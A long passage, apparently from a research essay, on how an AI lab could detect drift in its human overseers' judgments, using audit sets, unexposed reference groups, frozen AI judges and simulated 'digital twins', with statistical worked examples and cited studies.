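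√(0.14 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 points.

The observed rise is about four times that, and chance would almost never produce it.

For a single overseer with 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.14 / 100), or about 3.7 points, so a shift of 2.5 points would probably go undetected. At the usual 5% significance level, her acceptance rate would have to move by about 7 points for a 50% chance of detection and by about 10 points for an 80% chance. The laboratory could therefore be confident that its panel had drifted but have very little idea which overseers had changed.

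These figures assume that a person's changes are independent of each other, which is probably too optimistic. Someone in a forgiving mood on the day of the audit will be lenient on many cases. Even a correlation of 0.02 between one person's changes multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. The panel's standard error rises to about 1.0 point, and the auditor would miss the 2.5-point shift about three times in ten. If the auditor kept using a standard error of 0.6, they would report drift in about a quarter of audits where none had occurred. Returning the cases over several weeks should help, since a mood is less likely to last that long.

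Giving each person more cases barely reduces the standard error, which falls only to about 0.93 with 200 cases each. Having 400 overseers regrade ten cases each would reduce it to about 0.64 with the same 4,000 judgments as the original design. The number of cases per person matters because a hundred reports, at one afternoon each, would take up a large part of a reviewer's year. A laboratory with a small panel would have to use shorter cases, perhaps single passages or claims.

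Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried a very small audit of this kind with 63 researchers at Duke University. On a scale from 0 to 10, each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper. In a second round, typically about three weeks later, each rated the same published idea again, along with six AI ideas chosen to suit the first round's ratings. Nobody had told them that an idea would be repeated.

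The published idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. This result is compatible with no shift, so the evidence for directional drift is weaker than the paper's title implies. Zhang and colleagues could confidently distinguish a change in one person's rating from noise only if it was at least about 4.4 points, as expected with one repeated case per person.

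The repeated idea was still worth including. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, which a developer might have reported as progress, but the published idea, which had not changed, rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on the published idea, the AI ideas' gain disappeared (−0.16, interval −0.77 to 0.45). That interval is wide enough to allow for a modest real improvement, but the raw scores alone would have been weak evidence of one.

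### Setting the alarm

The auditor should decide what counts as an alarm before seeing the new verdicts. The procedure in NAEP's *t statistics* uses the average difference between new and old scores, divided by its standard error:

*t* = (mean new score − mean old score) / standard error of the difference.

If *t* falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, markers stop work until the trainer and the supervisor have a plan, which usually means discussing answers with the markers or retraining them. With large samples, about 15% of these alarms-or-not decisions go wrong when there is no real difference. NAEP accepts that rate in order to have one rule for every question. Exam organisers also set limits on agreement:

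| Check | Alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| NAEP, change in average score | *t* beyond ±1.5 | Marking stops until staff have a remedy |
| NAEP, agreement with old scores | More than 8 points from the earlier agreement between markers (10 points for questions with longer scales) | Staff investigate |
| Tyack and colleagues, agreement between two current TIMSS markers | Below 85%, 75% or 60% | A flag, further review, or possible removal of the question |
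| *Marking consistency metrics*, marks on seeds | Outside the tolerance for that answer | Guidance, retraining or a stop to marking |

A limit on agreement would be a poor way to detect one-way movement among the forty overseers. Their agreement falls from 86% to 83.8%, well within the 8-point drop NAEP allows. One-way movement would have to reach about 11% of all verdicts before agreement fell by 8 points. NAEP's limit of 1.5 on *t* would work much better, detecting the 3% movement about 84% of the time even with the correlated changes.

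A laboratory can probably tolerate a sensitive alarm too, as long as it responds by rereading the cases and asking people about their reasons. Frequent false alarms would do more harm if each one led straight to retraining.

### Changes an auditor would miss

An audit covers only the topics in the audit set. A hundred toxicology reports reveal little about how the reviewer now judges reports on immigration, and none of them can show how her standards have changed for a kind of output that did not exist when the laboratory took the snapshot. The laboratory can add new cases every year, but a case added this year only records how she judges it this year, after any drift that has already happened. (Whether to compare her with the first snapshot or the latest one is a harder question, which comes up again with drift that moves every reference point.)

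Audit cases also become less useful with repeated use, because reviewers may repeat old verdicts that they remember or have discussed with each other, which would hide drift. If the company trained the assistant on a reviewer's earlier grades, the assistant's new remarks on an old report might also steer her back toward her original grade. The company can keep audit cases out of the training data and use each batch for only one audit.

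Some cases need a different judgment now because the world has changed. Suppose the reviewer passed a report last year that found no kidney damage from the solvent, and a large new study has since found some. She now fails the report, applying the same standard as before. TIMSS staff look for old questions whose results have shifted in the same direction across many countries, and may drop a question that now works very differently. They want several kinds of evidence before dropping one.

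An auditor of overseers has to be even more careful about removing cases on which the whole panel changed its mind, because drift could also cause such changes. If the auditor removed every such case, the audit would show no drift however much the panel had drifted. It is safer to have a toxicologist from outside the panel list the reports that new research has made out of date, before anyone sees the new verdicts.

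Opposite changes can cancel out in the average, and this seems to happen in exam marking. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay markers through five successive periods and found that they drifted towards the mean. If severe markers become milder while mild ones become more severe, the panel's average may not move at all. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge studied essay marking that became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others, which a single overall score could easily hide.

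Raw disagreement helps in this situation. If 3% of the forty overseers' verdicts truly moved toward "acceptable" and another 3% moved the other way, the acceptance rate would stay the same, but disagreement would rise from 14% to about 18%. The auditor could also test each topic separately. But with ten independent topics and a 15% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 80%. A stricter limit for each topic would fix that, but the audit would then miss smaller shifts.

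An auditor who finds a real shift still doesn't know what caused it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the changes in rating were explained by an idea's place in the list, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day, the gap between rounds or the researcher's seniority, and found no significant effect. The researchers might have grown used to the rating scales or read something in those three weeks, or the AI ideas might have changed what they were comparing the published idea with. All 63 had seen AI ideas in the first round, so the study had no unexposed group to show how ratings would have changed without them.

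## Keeping a group of people unexposed to AI output

If a panel's standards shift over a year, the cause may be the AI assistant, or it may be something that affected everyone, such as news about bad research. A reference group that avoids AI output helps separate these explanations by showing how much people change without that exposure.

### Subtracting the reference group's change

In the simplest design, the laboratory recruits 80 people and picks 40 at random to oversee AI systems with help from an AI assistant. The other 40 do similar work without AI, such as grading reports that people wrote. If their work were quite different, the auditor couldn't separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of grading all day. All 80 judge the audit set before they start and again a year later. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody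 thought to measure.

Suppose the overseers' acceptance rate rises by 5 points over the year and the reference group's rises by 2. The auditor subtracts one change from the other:

estimated effect of exposure = 5 − 2 = 3 points.

Economists call this *difference-in-differences*, and often use it when they can't assign people at random. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. The groups don't have to start at the same level. If the reference group starts 10 points stricter than the overseers and would have stayed 10 points stricter without the exposure, that gap cancels out.

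The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the exposure both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Nobody can observe what the overseers would have done without the assistant. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, researchers can sometimes but not always test such assumptions. An auditor with several snapshots from before the overseers began using the assistant could at least check whether the two groups had changed by similar amounts until then.

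### When the first test changes people

Judging the audit set may change people, as repeated sessions may have done to the participants in the kidney study, whose rules became simpler. If this effect is the same in both groups, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it. But the audit may also alter how exposure affects people. A reviewer who has just judged a hundred cases may have thought harder about her standards, and may then notice when the assistant's output is moving her away from them. Colleagues who were never audited would drift further than she does, so the audit would underestimate the drift.

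The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a remedy in 1949, described in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011). His design randomly assigns people to four groups instead of two. Half of the exposed people and half of the unexposed people skip the first test, and everyone takes the last one. The table applies this design to the laboratory, with invented figures and a starting acceptance rate of 60%.

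| Group | Judges the cases at the start | Works with AI | Acceptance rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers with a snapshot | Yes | Yes | 65% |
| Overseers without a snapshot | No | Yes | 64% |
| Reference group with a snapshot | Yes | No | 62% |
| Reference group without a snapshot | No | No | 61% |

The two reference groups differ only in whether they took the first test, so taking it raised the rate by 1 point (62 − 61). *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* uses the same comparison to estimate the effects of practice and memory. Exposure added 3 points among people with a snapshot (65 − 62) and 3 among people without one (64 − 61), so the first test did not change the effect of exposure. If the exposed overseers without a snapshot had ended at 67%, exposure would have added 6 points for them, but a laboratory that had tested everybody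 at the start would have measured only 3.

McCambridge and colleagues found ten usable four-group trials, all about health or behaviour rather than judgment, and the evidence was inconsistent. In a Norwegian trial, some secondary school pupils trained to give sex education to their peers. Six months later, among pupils who were already sexually active at the start, 70% of those who had filled in an 80-item questionnaire before training reported using a condom, against 43% of those who had trained without filling it in. Among untrained pupils, the rates were 51% with the questionnaire and 52% without it. The training seemed to help only after the questionnaire had made pupils think about their own behaviour. But one of the four groups had only 49 pupils, and the differences were no longer significant after a year.

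In a trial of health education for Cherokee women, combining an interview with the education seems to have had the opposite effect. The education raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 percentage points among women whom researchers had interviewed first and by 13 points among the rest, though this difference may be due to chance. It is hard to predict from these trials whether an audit would change overseers, or in which direction.

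The extra groups are expensive. People without a snapshot have no earlier record to subtract, so the auditor has to compare their final acceptance rates directly, and ordinary differences in leniency between people add noise. A laboratory could run the four-group version once and return to two groups if the first test turned out not to affect the results.

### How many people it takes

The reference group also has noise of its own. With the correlated changes assumed earlier for a panel of 40 overseers judging 100 cases, each group's change has a standard error of about 1.02 points. The standard error of the difference is

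√(1.02² + 1.02²) ≈ 1.44 points.

At the usual 5% significance level, the estimate has to exceed about 2.8 points to count as drift. The auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of about 4 points, but would miss a 3-point effect 45% of the time.

*Contamination*, which is AI influence that reaches the reference group indirectly, makes detection harder still. Suppose that exposure really moves the overseers by 3 points, that other causes move everyone by 2, and that a third of the AI effect also reaches the reference group through friends and newspapers. The overseers still move by 5 points, but the reference group now moves by 2 + 1 = 3, and the estimate falls to 2. In general, if a fraction *c* of the true effect gets through, then

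estimate = (1 − *c*) × true effect.

If contamination shrinks a 3-point effect to 2 points, the auditor would miss it about seven times in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group would need about 73 people without contamination and about 164 with it.

An auditor who knew *c* could correct for it. For example, if the estimate were 3 points and a third of the effect leaked (*c* = 1/3), the true effect would be 3 / (2/3) = 4.5 points. But nobody seems to have measured *c* for moral judgments or for judgments of AI output. At *c* = 1, the estimate is zero whatever the size of the effect, so no correction can recover it.

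### Deciding what counts as unexposed

*Human uplift studies* compare people's performance at a task with and without AI, so the researchers who run them already have to keep some participants away from AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. These studies measure performance rather than lasting changes in judgment, but their difficulties with control groups apply fairly directly to unexposed reference groups.

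One difficulty with an unexposed group is that nobody works without technology. An interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any measured effect is relative to the tools the control group still has. A laboratory would have to decide whether its reference group may use machine translation, read the AI summaries above search results, or watch videos recommended by an algorithm.

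How much AI the reference group may use depends on what the laboratory wants to know. A group that used AI as much as ordinary users do would show how the oversight job affects people beyond the effects of ordinary use. Measuring the total effect of AI on overseers requires people with no exposure. Ordinary users are much easier to find, since more than a billion people use AI, but their habits keep changing. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large overall shift. If the laboratory recruited new ordinary users every year, each group would have had more contact with AI than the last.

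The audit itself also exposes the reference group to AI output. To judge the same hundred reports as the reviewer, the group has to read a hundred reports by an AI system, then read them again a year later. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* describes a similar problem in trials that encourage exercise. If researchers give everyone a pedometer, the control group may walk more too, and the programme will look less effective than it is.

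The laboratory could use reports that people wrote, or have people rewrite the AI's reports in their own words. But the audit might then miss some of the drift, because a reviewer who has grown used to cautious AI phrasing may judge human prose exactly as she did before. Showing the unexposed group a few short passages of AI text is probably the better compromise, since they would still read far less of it than the overseers read in a year.

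### Finding people who will work without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had difficulty with far milder restrictions (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it had found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. It began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

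By February 2026 METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI, and another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the reluctance.

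The missing people and tasks were likely to be those that AI helped most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones took 4% less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated how much of the speed-up this selection might hide. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with roughly 6% in METR's data overall. Selection alone could plausibly hide much of a speed-up that large.

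A reference group has to give up AI altogether, at home as well as at work, for a year or more, whereas METR's developers only had to give it up for half of the tasks they submitted. METR has considered having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, which is how a reference group works, but expects this would put off even more developers and make effects harder to detect. It also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay would probably help a laboratory too, but a shorter study would help less because the concern is about changes that build up over a long time.

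The damage refusals do to the estimate depends on when they happen. If all 80 recruits agree to either assignment before the random draw, the two groups remain comparable, but both consist only of people willing to go a year without AI. They may trust the assistant less than the laboratory's usual reviewers do, and so drift less. If people quit after learning that they have to abstain, the groups are no longer comparable. If the laboratory skips the random draw and recruits people who already avoid AI, they will differ from its overseers from the start. Difference-in-differences can remove a constant gap, such as abstainers being stricter about AI-written reports, but not a gap that would have widened anyway because abstainers were growing more hostile to AI.

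### AI wording in human speech

Even if the laboratory finds 40 reliable abstainers, they will still talk to people who use AI. The best evidence that AI's influence can spread through conversation comes from vocabulary. Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve", so linguists can track the spread of those words into human speech.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. They chose unscripted talk because a chatbot may have written a script. Twenty of the words that chatbots favour appeared in the recordings, and their use rose by about 23% on a weighted average. Their synonyms rose by only 3%, which could be chance. Five of the twenty words rose significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" fell. The researchers left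 open whether AI had caused the change or the language was changing anyway.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) came closer to establishing a cause in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, the latest version of which covers more than 800,000 podcast episodes. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a *synthetic control*, which serves as the reference group. It is a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release. The rise was smaller in a general sample of podcasts, at 9%, and there was none in sports podcasts.

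These researchers also had to keep their comparison free of contamination. They left close synonyms out of the mixture because ChatGPT was likely to affect those words too. Anderson and colleagues used synonyms as their baseline, so they may have underestimated the change if AI also raised the use of some synonyms.

Yakura and colleagues then studied how people pick up words in an experiment with 496 participants. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. A member of a reference group could hardly report AI influence passed on by people who don't notice it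 themselves.

The experiment did not test whether those participants passed the words on to others, but the researchers simulated this. In their model, a single source that talks to a great many people, as a popular chatbot does, changed the usage of simulated speakers who had no contact with it. They concluded that human language is no longer an independent baseline for comparison with machine language.

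Members of a reference group who avoid conversation with AI users can still be exposed to AI-influenced writing in the news. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared human text with continuations by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find the words that the model overuses in each language. Those words have become more common in published news, while matched baseline words have not. Journalists may have picked up the words or used AI to draft the articles, but the group's members read the result either way.

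Contamination may also push people away from AI-sounding language. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell, ending 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. By then the press had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular. If a reference group reads enough jokes about AI prose, it may become stricter about anything that sounds like a chatbot. The subtraction would then exaggerate the overseers' drift.

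The vocabulary studies measure only word use, and someone who says "meticulous" more often has not necessarily changed their mind about what makes a good toxicology report. Standards may spread more slowly than vocabulary, or hardly at all. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that *c* is zero.

### Limiting the leaks

Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover, or indirect influence, from contamination, in which control participants break the rules and use AI themselves. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug.

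The experts suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites, monitoring use, and recruiting people who don't know one another. They also suggested an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. The researchers can then leave out the data from those who did. But these were presumably the people who found abstaining hardest, so leaving them out makes the remaining group even less like the overseers.

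The laboratory could also check the reference group's vocabulary for signs of AI influence. It could ask members to explain each verdict in a few sentences, then count the words that current AI models overuse. A rise would be a warning that AI influence was getting through, though a steady count wouldn't prove that the group's standards were untouched. Someone would have to keep the list of words up to date, because the words that models overuse change, as happened with "delve".

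For most laboratories, a staged rollout seems a better place to start than recruiting people who commit to avoiding AI. Companies often introduce new products in stages, and one interviewee thought researchers should make more use of this. If a laboratory gave a new assistant to half its reviewers in January and to the rest in July, the second half would serve as a reference group for six months. The two halves would do the same job, and nobody would have to give up anything they already had. But the second half would be less exposed to AI rather than unexposed, and the comparison would only show the effect of that assistant.

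### Whether unexposed people can judge the cases

Even a perfectly isolated reference group can show only that exposure changed a reviewer's judgment, not whether the change was an improvement. Suppose the assistant has taught the reviewer that the report-writing system often gets doses wrong. She starts to check them and fails a report that the reference group passes. Her verdict is the better one, but the subtraction records it only as an effect of exposure. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became better at judging the moving dots, and a comparison with an unexposed group would have counted that improvement as drift too.

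The reference group's verdicts would mean very little in many cases that require expertise. On a toxicology question, for example, 40 people with no AI assistant and no knowledge of toxicology would mostly be grading the prose. The laboratory could give them a human toxicologist to consult, but a toxicologist who keeps up with the field probably uses AI. The design works better for cases that need no special knowledge, such as whether a chatbot should help someone read a partner's private messages. An unexposed person can judge such cases as well as anyone, and a laboratory has good reason to protect that kind of judgment.

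Isolation may also change the people in the group. Suppose the abstainers spend a year in each other's company and become 2 points stricter for reasons unrelated to AI. This cancels the 2-point rise they would have shared with everyone else, so their acceptance rate stays the same, and the auditor attributes all 5 points of the overseers' change to exposure instead of only 3. Recruiting people who lead ordinary, separate lives reduces this risk, but they will encounter more AI influence.

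### Christiano and Dai on insulated deliberation

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai have argued about isolation on a much larger scale. Christiano worries that competition between people, companies and states will speed up as AI systems take over more of it, and will push everyone towards whatever values help them win. He would like people to have the time and safety to work out what they want. Halting competition would be a lot to ask, because it would mean halting economic growth as well as war, so he proposes to *decouple* deliberation from competition. AI systems would compete on people's behalf, earning them money and keeping them safe, while people deliberated separately at a human pace. Once people knew what they wanted, they would direct the AI systems to use the influence they had accumulated to achieve it.

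Christiano doesn't think this can work completely. People have to talk to each other to deliberate, and talking gives them chances to manipulate each other. Two parties could deliberate separately for a long time, but they would learn nothing from each other and might come back as enemies. He also finds it scary to remove competition, because it limits foolishness. At present, communities that reason badly tend to lose ground to those that reason better. If a community's resources were secure whatever it believed, it could keep making the same mistakes and then spend those resources on something insane.

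Dai took this last worry much further, suggesting that people may have deliberated as well as they have only because of competition. In Dai's account, today's standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because societies that adopted them conquered others or became richer. Without such pressure, a society's standards might decay or drift. Dai compared beliefs to clothes, which people choose partly for what they signal to others, so fashions change without improving.

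Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. Dai agreed that direct evidence would be hard to find, but pointed to acquaintances who had become immovably convinced of conspiracy theories about an American election, and asked what would make people "snap out of" such ideas. Dai thought it likely that humanity would lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Nobody could check these guesses, but even on his lower estimate, Christiano considered the problem comparable in importance to AI alignment.

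Dai's objection to insulated deliberation applies in a weaker form to a reference group, which is a small, temporary case of it. A year is short for standards of reasoning to decay, but nothing in the design would correct the group if they did. Instead of one group of forty, the laboratory could keep four groups of ten who never meet. If the groups diverged by more than noise would explain, isolation would be a likely cause, and the auditor would trust the comparison less. The laboratory could also include some cases with known answers, so that members sometimes learn they were wrong.

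### The homeschoolers in the year 3000

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described a future in which insulation works too well. In his example, some Christian families in the year 3000 still educate their children at home and tell them that our planet is only a few thousand years old. He assumes that the more obvious disasters don't happen, so AI systems do what people ask, power stays widely spread, and nobody needs a job. The outside world still becomes frightening, because AI produces extremely compelling media and it becomes worthwhile to design a scam for each individual. AI also makes isolation easier. It can write ten thousand good novels that suit a family's beliefs, teach a child advanced calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and check every message for signs of doubt. If people also stop dying of old age, a group's beliefs no longer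 change through new generations replacing old ones.

Shlegeris's friends tend to answer that people would give up such beliefs if they thought about them for long enough. He thinks his friends wrongly assume that everyone's psychology is like their own. He expects that most people, if they had to choose between a belief at the core of their identity and a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were better informed", would keep the belief and switch to an AI that agrees with them.

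One commenter doubted that the community would stay isolated, because most people would sooner or later talk to an honest chatbot that cared about their welfare and patiently changed their minds. Shlegeris replied that people inside the community would struggle to tell an honest chatbot from one trying to take all their money, and that it is perfectly reasonable for them to have their own AI screen both. Another commenter hoped that philosophers might eventually agree on what makes an argument good, so that nobody would need to force a resolution. A sceptic answered that many people would judge any such account by whether it threatened their existing beliefs.

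Isolating people from AI output protects them from manipulation, but it also keeps out correction, and they can't easily tell which of the two they are missing. The homeschoolers' isolation is dangerous mainly because it is permanent and because they control their own share of the future. A laboratory can avoid both problems by letting members of its reference group go home after a year or two and by giving the group no power to overrule the overseers. But the members' replacements will have spent those years in a world with more AI.

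## Using a frozen or simulated overseer as the reference

A saved AI model stays as it was on the day the laboratory saved it. No living reference group can do this, partly because its members talk to colleagues who use chatbots. A saved model can also judge cases that didn't exist when it was saved. If the company's system starts producing interactive risk calculators next year instead of written reports, the reviewer's old grades will include nothing comparable to her new ones. A runnable snapshot, or frozen model, of her could grade the calculators too, and the auditor could compare its grades with hers.

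A laboratory only has to keep a copy of an AI grader to use it as the reference, but for a human grader it has to build a model of the person, and that model will be wrong about some things.

### AI judges with saved weights

A new version of an AI model has new *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and this can change its judgments a good deal. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 12 AI models to mark student essays in Portuguese and English. In all five comparisons between an older model and its successor, the two differed in how harshly they marked by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched models between two years could have recorded a fall of that size even if its pupils' writing had not changed.

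Versions can also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three models whose weights anyone can download. They describe a judge's score roughly as

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*).

Here *z* stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, *w* for the weight it gives each one, *b* for its general leniency, and *g* for how it converts the total into a score on the scale. If only *b* changes, every score moves in the same direction and a simple correction will fix it. If *w* changes, some proposals change places in the ranking, and the laboratory has to score them again. If *g* becomes flat, nearly every proposal gets the same score, so the new judge is useless for comparing them.

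The newer version of Qwen was mostly just more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Only its scoring had failed, because it still wrote comments specific to each proposal and, when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects, listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't appear when the same model judged code. An auditor who tracked only the average score would have seen just a somewhat more lenient judge.

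A laboratory can avoid all this by keeping the old version, but only if it has the weights. One of Sunkavalli's judges, an older Claude model, became unavailable halfway through the study because its provider had classed it as "legacy". *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may also update a model without telling anyone. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a check for judges that run on someone else's servers, similar to the seeds in exam marking. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. The cases and labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. This check caught an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 of Li's test runs. Li also tried the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new result. It raised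 a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm.

An overseer with saved weights can still give a different verdict if the prompt changes, as the Mistral case shows, or if the layout of the input changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. One of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. The laboratory therefore has to save the exact prompts and the format of the cases along with the weights.

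Sampling adds further variation, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, but two runs can still differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can slightly change the total, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affect the output.

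*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this hardware variation is negligible when the model gives a word a probability near 0 or 1, and significant when the probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8. If a frozen judge answers "pass" or "fail", its verdicts should therefore vary mostly on close cases, much as the kidney participants' did. The auditor can measure the judge's noise floor in an afternoon by running it several times on the same cases. Averaging the runs makes the verdict steadier but, as Sunkavalli found, not more accurate, because the judge's faults remain.

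Many laboratories already have a rough snapshot of their human reviewers' judgment, in the form of a model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The model learned from reviewers' choices up to a certain date, and a laboratory that keeps an old copy can run it on new answers. But it blends all the reviewers' choices together, so it can't show which reviewer has changed.

### Models of a particular person

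The best-known attempt to simulate individuals is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played some economic games. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript and told it to answer as the person would.

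The first version of the paper became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that the simulations got 85% of answers right. It means that they matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for the survey:

| How the answer was predicted | Matches the person's answer | As a share of the person's own consistency |
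|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Dividing by people's own consistency is fair, since no model can predict an answer that the person would change by next week. But the last column makes weak methods look better than they are. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% without using any information about the individual. The best simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency, which is still a good result. On the economic games, where participants could earn real money, the interviews didn't help, since predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well.

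Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers came to the real ones on the scale, was 74.8%. The same language model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

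The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers partly from other answers in the same survey, while Peng and colleagues used new studies on subjects that the 500 questions might barely cover. A better language model may have helped too, although Peng's team tried several newer ones without much improvement. The twins in Peng's study resembled the model's default answers more than they resembled the people. Park's team found the opposite in a similar check of their best simulation, which matched the person 73% of the time and the default answer 64%.

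A reviewer's twin would face something closer to Peng and colleagues' test, because it must judge cases unlike those it was built from. Their twins also did worse on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable, and judgments about acceptable AI behaviour are often of that sort. The twins were also more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts. If the reviewer has slowly come to share her assistant's relaxed view of some practice, a twin built on a similar language model may have held that view from the start. The auditor would then find that the reviewer and her twin agree, even though the reviewer's view has changed.

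Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report another failure that matters for moral judgments. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in a scenario where it carries risks, a sign that they mind harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing. The twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model.

A snapshot of last January's reviewer has to come from things she said then, because the laboratory can't just build a twin today and tell it to answer as of that date. Zhang and Ma tested this approach with data from the COVID-19 pandemic, when attitudes were changing quickly. They gave the models the survey date and a description of events at the time. The models usually recognised the date, but for three of the four, accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point regardless of the information given. *Synthetic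 Personalities* (2026) recommends long-running panels as raw material because they record how the same person changes over the years. A laboratory could imitate this by interviewing its reviewers every year and keeping the transcripts.

The laboratory also needs to freeze the language model that simulates the reviewer. Park and colleagues caution that the closed model they used may change between versions. An open-weight model, which the laboratory could store itself, was 69.0% accurate on the survey, compared with 72.8% for the closed model. Training the open-weight model on other participants' answers raised its accuracy to 75.2%, but those included answers to the same questions it had to predict. If the reference reviewer dates from last January, the laboratory would have no such answers for kinds of output that first appeared later.

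### Error on unfamiliar cases

Suppose the laboratory builds a snapshot of the reviewer and tests it straight away on some reports it has not seen. She passes 60% of them and the snapshot passes 62%. A year later, she passes 70% of the new risk calculators and the snapshot passes 63%. The auditor can use the same subtraction as with a reference group:

estimated drift = (70 − 63) − (60 − 62) = 9 points.

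This assumes that the snapshot is still 2 points too lenient, which may not hold for risk calculators because its training data included none. If it is 7 points too harsh on them, last year's reviewer would also have passed 70%, and she hasn't drifted. The figures fit both explanations equally well, and only the reviewer as she was a year ago could show which is right.

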